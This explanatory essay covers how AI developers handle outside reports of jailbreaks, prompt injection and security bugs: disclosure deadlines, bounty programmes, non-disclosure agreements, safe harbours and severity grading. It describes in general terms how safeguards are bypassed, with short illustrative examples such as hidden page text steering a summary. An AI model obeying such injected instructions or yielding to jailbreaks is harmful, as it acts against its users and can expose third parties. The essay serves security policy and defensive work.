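# How AI developers respond to vulnerability reports from outside researchers, and why some researchers publish attack datasets instead

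## How software flaws are disclosed, and what is different about AI models

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker, the public or both about a security weakness in the product. Its customs come from ordinary software, such as browsers and the operating systems of computers and phones. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to users, now receive similar reports from academics, hobbyists and professional testers. Many of these reports concern a model's behaviour and describe ways to get past its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from producing material that the developer's rules forbid.

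The developer then has to judge whether the report describes a real fault, how serious the fault is and what to change. The researcher has to choose when to publish and how much. Some researchers describe their finding in general terms, and others release the full set of attack prompts as a dataset that anyone can run against any model. Both sides took their expectations of each other from software security, whose customs rest on assumptions that only partly hold for AI models.

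### Keeping quiet, coordinating, or publishing at once

Someone who finds a flaw in a program may keep it private because they want to use or sell it, see no point in reporting it, or have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the maker. They may also argue that a flaw nobody else knows about harms nobody. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches widely used software for security flaws, accepts that reasoning but disputes that nobody else knows. It says attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that researchers report, and it designs its rules with that possibility in mind.

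Full disclosure, at the other extreme, means publishing the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. This warns users and puts pressure on the maker, but it also gives attackers the same information at the same time.

Coordinated disclosure falls between the two. The researcher tells the maker privately, stays quiet for a limited period (the embargo) and publishes once a fix is out or the period has ended. In its older form, the maker chose the length of the embargo, on the view that publishing any earlier exposes users needlessly. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for more than a decade before the team adopted deadlines, and they were dissatisfied because many fixes took over six months and some never came. They kept reporting privately but set a 90-day deadline instead of letting the maker choose the date.

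Ninety days became the usual compromise because it gives the maker time to reproduce the fault, then write, test and ship a patch before outsiders learn the details, while the researcher gets a publication date that doesn't depend on anyone's permission. Users normally get a patch, and if they don't, they at least find out that they are exposed. By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch, so makers fixed 95.5% in time. One maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and it notes that some makers moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from that priority.

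Other organisations chose different periods. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to makers, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left by a faulty patch, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for flaws that the company's own staff and models find in other companies' software, though OpenAI keeps the right to publish when it judges that the public interest requires it.

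Disclosure deadlines began to shorten in November 2026. Project Zero announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) that it would publish flaws 90 days after a report, whether or not a fix existed, and would shorten this to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new periods cover only reports that Anthropic sends to others from January 2027 onwards. They do not generally apply to bugs that outside researchers report to Anthropic (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

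The change came because an embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and language models have made flaws easier to find. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the argument of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst who told an online shop about a serious flaw and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the distributors of Linux, but third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw broke it within hours. Those are anecdotes, but Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives a broader count, putting duplicate reports to the company's reward programme at 15 times the 2023 level. Some of that rise presumably comes from more people reporting, and not only from flaws becoming easier to find.

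Shorter deadlines have critics. Software makers warned Project Zero that they would fix bugs with a deadline before worse bugs without one, and that a company that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

### One report from discovery to advisory

On 30 October 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS Frameworks, a part of Apple's desktop operating system. The entry in Project Zero's *reporting transparency* lists only the recipient, the product, the report date and the deadline, 28 January 2027. The technical details are still private, but such reports follow a set procedure.

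The researcher writes a detailed technical description, often with a proof of concept (a short piece of code that triggers the fault), and sends it to the maker's security contact along with the deadline. The team logs the report in a tracker that only its members can read. Within about a week, it announces that a report exists. Willis (2025) introduced this step as a trial, and the team hoped it would help companies further down the supply chain prepare.

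The maker's engineers run the proof of concept, trace the failure to a piece of code and rewrite it. Project Zero's researchers often suggest a patch, or check that the maker's patch covers the whole fault. The maker then ships an update, usually with a security bulletin. The flaw may also receive a severity score and a CVE number, which identifies it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE manages.

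Under the rule in force when Apple received the report, the team waited another 30 days for users to install the update. In the example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. The November rule ends that wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If a maker says it will not fix a bug, the team publishes the report straight away and treats the bug as an ordinary defect. That gives makers a reason to assess reports carefully before dismissing them.

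### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

The literature on AI needs several terms for what a researcher reports, while software security has one main term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines four and presents a shared reporting form, designed after a survey of 12 existing systems.

- A **flaw** is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.
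- A **vulnerability** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of security professionals.
- A **hazard** is the same thing in the vocabulary of safety engineers.
- An **incident** is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

Suppose a shop's chatbot will give any customer's delivery address to a person who asks in the right way. A security engineer would call this flaw a vulnerability, and it exists from the day the shop switches the chatbot on. An incident occurs when a stranger obtains an address.

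An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), kept the CVE catalogue's narrow definition of a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. It defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, the developer's own account of what the model is for determines what counts as a flaw. The 2026 definition also covers unwritten policies, so a developer cannot avoid it by making few commitments.

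Reports about AI products also mix up three kinds of problem. A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a pupil recasts a question as a scene in a play and gets the full answer from a tutoring model trained to give only hints. A **prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, which the model follows against its user's wishes. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the summary praises a brand of flour because of an instruction in invisible text on the page. A **conventional security bug** is a flaw in the surrounding code, and could exist in a service with no model. For example, a customer changes a number in the web address of a chat service and sees the titles of a stranger's conversations, because a programmer forgot to check who was asking.

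Developers may route security bugs and jailbreaks differently. In a December 2025 version of its *responsible disclosure policy*, Anthropic took security bugs through its formal process and asked for jailbreaks to be sent to a separate address.

### Where a model departs from the procedure

An engineer who receives a report of a software flaw begins by reproducing the flaw. With an AI model, the same input can draw a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model complied. An engineer can therefore easily fail to reproduce a jailbreak that was reported accurately. If a jailbreak has a one in twenty chance of working on each attempt, and attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95 to the tenth power), and needs 59 attempts for a 95%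 chance of seeing it work at least once.

When failures are measured as a rate, someone must also decide which errors count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a simple method for getting any message past the filter is very useful. There are also outputs that a developer would not tolerate even once. Each report has to be judged individually, and a developer can reject a valid one on statistical grounds that the reporter cannot check.

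The engineer also has to know which system to test. A software report gives a version number, but users of a hosted model often cannot see which version answered them, and the developer may change it without notice. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people use through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product. Developers told them that acting on a report requires these details and the reporter's location, but most of the forms in the survey have fields for little more than the model's name.

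Most software reports go to whoever maintains the code, but a single jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Researchers showed in 2023 that attacks can transfer between models. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each developer. Some software flaws also affect several vendors, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist to relay reports of them. Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected several chip makers, stayed private for 216 days, under one of only ten exceptions that Google had made among 2,103 Project Zero deadlines. Jailbreaks may routinely affect several developers, which was rare for software flaws. When a company builds its product on another developer's model, an outsider also cannot tell which of the two should receive the report.

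The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to repair. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that caused a conventional bug, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters set in training. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. A developer can also add a filter around the model. None of these is like correcting a line of code, and a flaw that has gone from one version may return in the next. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that OpenAI excludes model issues from its bug bounty, the programme that pays for reports, partly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". If nobody can define "fixed", an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed has no clear end. A deadline based only on the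 number of days avoids this problem. Silvanovich gives disputes over whether a bug is fixed as one reason for the November rule, though she is discussing software.

A hosted model is in one respect easier to repair than a program, because the developer changes it on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once. Attackers also have no patch to reverse-engineer, so there is much less reason to fear that they will learn the flaw from its fix.

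The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can by contrast publish a better version but cannot recall or alter the copies that people have already downloaded. Old software also stays in use, but its owner is usually the person at risk and so has a reason to update. Someone who wants harmful output from a model has a reason to keep the copy that produces it. An embargo of any length will not get those copies fixed and can only delay when more people learn the technique.

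The harm from a jailbroken model may also consist of text, such as instructions that the developer wanted to withhold. A conventional vulnerability lets someone read, change or block something that belongs to someone else, but a model can give its user these instructions without anyone breaking into an account or taking data. The CVE definition does not obviously cover this kind of harm.

Publishing a jailbreak prompt carries a different risk from publishing a software bug. Project Zero defends releasing details of unfixed bugs by arguing that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. A jailbreak prompt is much closer to a finished tool, because a stranger could paste the same text that proves the flaw to the developer into the same model. The choice between describing an attack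 and printing it therefore matters more than it usually does in software.

### A procedure designed for models

Cattell and colleagues proposed a new procedure, coordinated flaw disclosure, to address these differences. In the model card, the document that describes a model, the developer states what the model is for (its intent) and which known problems the developer cannot or will not fix within about a year (its scope). A reporter submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer first checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter.

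To account for the way models change, software would also verify the samples automatically and rerun them against later versions to detect flaws that return. A "common use" clause would bring a use within scope if enough people relied on a general-purpose model for it, even if the model's card did not mention it.

The panel is the most useful part of the proposal. If a software maker turns a reporter away, the reporter can publish and let others repeat the test. Outsiders often cannot settle a dispute over rates that way when the model is closed and changing. The card is the weak part, because developers write the standard they will be judged against. The proposal mentions that the card for one of Mistral's models was too sparse to support the process, and adoption would depend on the developers. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial with real reports, developers and adjudicators at DEF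 CON 32, a large hacker convention, in 2024.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

Some people think AI doesn't need its own disclosure procedure. They hold what Piao and colleagues call an outcome-oriented view, in which the security property a failure breaks matters more than its cause. If a command makes a system leak customers' data, they consider that a vulnerability whether the command exploited a database query or a language model. Existing policies would therefore cover it, and the system's maker should pay for the report.

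Companies' practice gives this some support. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code, although its disclosure policy does not mention AI. Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 companies and found that problems described by the security goal they violate were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. Because 82% of the companies have no AI-specific rules, the researchers also infer that most share the outcome-oriented view. That inference looks weak, since the 82% includes the 36% with no disclosure policy at all.

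The argument is convincing for conventional bugs and for any prompt injection that exposes data or takes an action the user did not want. It is weaker for a jailbreak that yields only text. Piao and colleagues explain the sceptical position by comparing AI models to spell-checkers. On this view, nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, and the difference with AI is that people expect more of makers in preventing harm. But a spell-checker only corrects spelling, while a model may supply knowledge that its user lacked. Developers build safeguards because they accept some responsibility for that, so they can hardly treat every report of a failed safeguard as a complaint about the user's conduct.

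## The reporting channels that AI developers offer

In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now run such programmes, but pay for jailbreaks only in a narrow field. Most companies that sell AI products either have no reporting channel or have one whose rules don't mention AI.

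### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took their 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. The sample includes developers of large models, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building models, but leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, the researchers searched bug bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files (short files in which a website lists its security contact), then checked the company's own site.

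The researchers found 168 policies, some little more than an email address. They divided each one into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, to see how complete it was. Forty-eight policies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers extracted 422 passages from these and coded each by theme. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance).

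Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies offered only a contact address. The 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws were 18% of the sample. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% having no channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The researchers suggest that those products may be harder for attackers to reach.

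The 48 companies were much more willing to accept some kinds of flaw than others. Each percentage in the table is a share of the policies that mention that flaw, either to accept or to exclude it, so several are based on very few policies.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times mentioned | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
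| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Adversarial example (an input altered to cause an error) | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

Only three companies in the sample, about 1%, say they accept reports of jailbreaks. More say they accept reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their own property.

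Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because such reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the behaviour was hard to reproduce. Meta rules out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Many real jailbreaks would fail this standard because they work on only some attempts. Of 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same payment scale for all flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

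Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles: proactive, silent and restrictive. Of the 46 proactive companies (17%), nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their lists with little explanation. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, kept AI issues out of their main programme but gave an alternative address, without payment. The 115 silent companies (44%) have a channel but have not updated its rules for AI, although 49 of them use a platform whose submission form has categories for AI flaws. The 103 restrictive companies (39%) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. By these counts, 53 companies (the 46 proactive ones and the seven that refuse) have taken a position on AI flaws, but the researchers counted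 only 48 that mention them, so it is safer to treat the smaller groups as approximate.

The researchers also used archived copies to trace how the policies changed. Tripadvisor was the first to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Changes stayed rare until 2023. At least twenty companies revised their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025.

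The study covers written rules, and a company may well fix flaws that its rules don't mention. Ten companies also ran private programmes whose terms the researchers could not see. Even so, the channels seem poorly suited to the AI failures on public record. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the roughly 320 incidents that the researchers linked to companies in the sample, but only 5% of companies accept reports about such content. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of incidents and the other a share of companies. The incident database also relies heavily on press coverage, which favours easily visible failures.

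### The rules at five large developers

OpenAI has changed its rules since the study. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without meeting the usual definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The program mainly covers prompt injection against agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. To qualify, the injected text must make the agent leak data or do something harmful at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and of ways around account suspensions and similar controls.

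The 50% threshold spares engineers many reports that they could not reproduce, but it could also exclude harmful attacks. An attacker who hides an instruction on a busy web page could do a lot of damage with a method that works on one visitor in twenty.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from this programme. Its examples of what it does not want are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix with a discrete step. It also runs private programmes for particular kinds of harm.

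Anthropic's public bounty pays for flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. In the bounty's May 2026 terms, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but asks people to email such findings with enough detail to replicate them. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) closed a separate disclosure programme and directed that programme's users to the bounty. A newcomer could easily miss the route for jailbreaks. The security.txt file on Anthropic's website points to the company's general disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and gives a different email address for jailbreaks from the one in the bounty terms.

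Google extended its bug bounty rewards to AI products in 2023 and launched a dedicated program for them two years later. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new program pays for reports of security and abuse problems but not for reports of prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment issues, which Google still encourages people to submit. By the launch, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. SecurityWeek gives the highest reward as $20,000, while heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives it as $30,000.

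Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content. The two companies' programmes concentrate on conventional problems such as data theft and access to other users' accounts. Meta is one of the nine active supporters in the Edinburgh study, so even a company in that group may reject jailbreak reports. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address, where Barton-Cooper's own report of a universal jailbreak received only an automated reply. He and Gleave are therefore writing partly about their own experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

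### Google's reasons for not paying

Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* why its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. A bounty also rewards whoever reports a flaw first, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. Google has said elsewhere that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and that fixing problems with a model's content takes long-term work across several disciplines. It concludes that a bounty is the wrong way to handle these problems and relies instead on reporting tools inside its products.

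Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim about long-term work, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", produced no acknowledgement and no way to follow up. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular response, and neither has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of requests.

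Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable when a jailbreak makes a model swear, but much weaker when the output could help someone build a weapon, because the potential victims are other people. Duplicate reports do make it hard to decide whom to pay, but Google could avoid that problem with an unpaid channel that accepts descriptions of methods. Google's strongest reason is that there may be no end to jailbreaks, so a bounty could keep paying for new ones without making the model much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce that problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which are rarer and which they test against a fixed set of questions.

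### Closed programmes for biology and an open one for hacking

OpenAI opened its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* in April 2026, asking researchers to find one prompt that would make the model answer five biological safety questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. At the end of that month, GPT-5.6 became the only model in scope, with later models to follow.

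Anthropic gives accepted participants in its bug bounty programme a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with its current safeguards (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). It sets each payment at its own discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. Its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, launched in August 2024, paid at most $15,000 and covered several high-risk fields, including chemical weapons. That bounty and another in 2025, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released.

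The published terms of both companies' current programmes mention only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programmes as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who obtained chemical weapons instructions from Claude would apparently have to report this to Anthropic's general email address.

Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking (cyber jailbreaks) has very different terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out. Anthropic announced the programme in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) had already reported the plan after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model.

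| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, model outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, hacking | Anyone | None | Findings, once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

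Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic needed to show the government that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. The timing supports them, but Anthropic may also reasonably want more secrecy in biology. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, defenders can usually patch it, but there is no comparable fix for a new pathogen.

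That would not explain why the open programme pays nothing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. A programme with no reward does little to reduce that incentive, though researchers who want to publish have a good reason to join it.

### Non-disclosure agreements and shared flaws

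A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises to keep certain information secret. NDAs are a particular problem when one jailbreak works on several developers' models.

Researchers in Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. On a plain reading, a researcher whose jailbreak also defeats other developers' safeguards must get Anthropic's consent before telling them. A researcher who has also signed OpenAI's agreement must work out whether a report to one company breaches the contract with the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call such reports legally ambiguous.

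Anthropic could itself pass on the finding, because participants let it use, share and publish their data indefinitely, but it does not promise to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has also arranged for its members to share this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement.

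In its general disclosure policy, by contrast, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a conventional flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and says it will never try to restrict such reports. A researcher may therefore need permission to warn other affected companies about a universal biological jailbreak but not about an ordinary web security bug, although the jailbreak is potentially much more dangerous.

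There is a good case for some confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, other people can use it to get dangerous material. The test questions are also sensitive, and details of the filters could help someone get around them. Secrecy can make sense even after a fix, because the same technique may still work on another developer's model, though that is also a reason to tell the other developer quickly.

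Critics of these agreements object mostly to how much they cover and how long they last. Under the older custom in software security, researchers waited a few months before publishing and could meanwhile share the finding privately with other affected companies. An NDA with no end date prevents both publication and private sharing. Governments and the public then cannot tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly developers repair them, which benefits developers with embarrassing records. The terms may also deter capable people, though a few forum comments cannot show how many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments about OpenAI's biology bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, including one from a person who was interested in the area but thought an NDA was a lot to ask.

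Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers report to governments and other affected developers. This seems a better balance, because it withholds the material an attacker could use directly without hiding that a safeguard failed. The open cyber programme already gives researchers most of these freedoms, so Anthropic evidently doesn't consider a broad NDA necessary for every dangerous jailbreak.

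### How OpenAI and Anthropic report flaws to others

Both companies also find flaws in other people's software, and their rules for reporting those flaws give them more freedom than they allow researchers who report to them.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what happens if a program's maintainers do not respond. After 15 days of silence, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator. It then publishes when its usual disclosure period ends. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days. In ordinary cases, maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.

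Anthropic sets no such timetable for conventional bugs reported to it. It asks the researcher not to tell anyone else that the flaw even exists until it gives written permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, and it says that it fully supports the right to publish. But there is no date after which the researcher can publish without permission, and if Anthropic stopped responding, she could not take the finding to a coordinator without breaking the rules. Under both policies, the organisation that has to fix a flaw generally decides how serious it is.

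OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets the company publish flaws it has reported to others, without the recipient's consent, if the recipient is unresponsive, has not acted with appropriate diligence, or materially disagrees with OpenAI about severity. OpenAI may also inform government agencies and other bodies that handle vulnerability reports. It generally will not take part in bug bounty programmes when it reports a flaw, so it does not have to accept another company's bounty terms. Researchers who want OpenAI's $50,000 reward, by contrast, must sign an NDA, and some commenters on Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission.

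Some of this difference is defensible, because publishing a software flaw after a patch usually does limited harm, while a jailbreak may still work on other models. That does not justify the missing deadline for conventional bugs in Anthropic's own systems, since Anthropic sets a deadline when it reports the same kind of flaw to others.

### Legal exposure and safe harbours

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who tests a model for jailbreaks has to make requests that the developer's usage policies forbid, which can put her account at risk before she has found anything to report. She may also worry about legal action.

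Companies can reduce that risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the policies that do not. Only 36% of the policies without AI rules set out any compliance requirements, and three quarters of those named no particular law, so researchers had to work out what "all applicable laws and regulations" meant.

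A safe harbour in a company's policy doesn't necessarily protect someone who tests its model. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. But it decides who acted in good faith, and it excludes adversarial testing of models from the policy. It also makes no promise about suspending accounts. Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, but a researcher who does so can't be sure that the safe harbour applies to her.

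Longpre and other researchers had tried to close this gap in a 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by asking developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters a good deal because a developer can close an account far more easily than it can bring a lawsuit, and a researcher without an account cannot check whether a flaw still exists.

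HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programmes, now has an AI safe harbour that it records separately from its general one. Its record for the disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026 showed the general safe harbour in place but left the AI field empty. In the record for the bounty that replaced it, both fields were empty that month. The fields may be empty only because nobody had filled them in, and the bounty terms still include Anthropic's own promise not to take legal action. But researchers cannot confirm from these records that Anthropic had adopted the AI safe harbour.

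The closed biology programmes offer clearer permission to test. Anthropic gives participants a model and authorises them to attack it, provided they do nothing else with that access. However, participants must sign an NDA. Researchers who study biological jailbreaks therefore have to choose between explicit permission to test and the freedom to publish, because neither company has a programme that offers both.

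Developers also face legal risks when they receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue its developer for negligence. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to answer a report. The argument is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer that ignored a report for this reason, and reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were understaffed.

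## How developers grade a reported jailbreak and what a fix consists of

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to reproduce the behaviour, check whether its rules cover it, decide how serious the behaviour is, change something and reply. Developers publish little about how they do this. Anthropic has published more than most because the US government restricted its two newest models in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak, and the company wanted to explain why it considered the report minor.

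### From reproduction to reply

The developer has to reproduce the jailbreak, which may take many attempts, and check whether the output works. A model may write code that looks like a working attack but fails when someone runs it, and an engineer without the relevant expertise may not notice. To judge whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything new, the developer also has to compare the output with what attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the tasks in the June report to at least eight other models, including two from OpenAI.

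The next step is to check scope. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign work, such as debugging or repairing known flaws, should go through.

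Some reports fall outside all four groups. For example, Anthropic's cyber filters do not cover scams or cheating in games. The company also does not treat it as a security risk when someone gets Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), which Anthropic publishes itself.

A successful bypass may not reach anything dangerous, because Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets an answer that only the margin would have blocked, narrow harmful if it unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

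A jailbreak's severity is meant to determine how fast the developer acts. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It has set no comparable timetable for less serious findings. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it says it will notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

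Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of them. They also say that developers dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

### Why researchers dispute the grades

Developers grade reports about their own products, often by rubrics they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this lowers the grades, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Grades also vary between companies, and a finding that one developer puts in its top category may be of little interest to another.

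A researcher who gets a low grade cannot tell whether the developer found the model's answers inaccurate or accepted them but decided that the information was easy to find elsewhere. She could answer either objection with evidence if she knew which one applied. A public dispute has the same problem. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic had not yet published its severity scale, so outsiders had no agreed test to apply.

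Developers have a good reason to keep part of a rubric secret. A full marking scheme for biological questions would tell an attacker which details make an answer dangerous. A high grade can bring researchers money and recognition, so they also have an interest in the result, and letting them grade their own findings would be no better.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a submission qualifies as severe. An independent expert would hear appeals. A developer could overrule that expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include such cases in published totals. These rules would make a habit of low grading visible, though the conflict of interest would remain.

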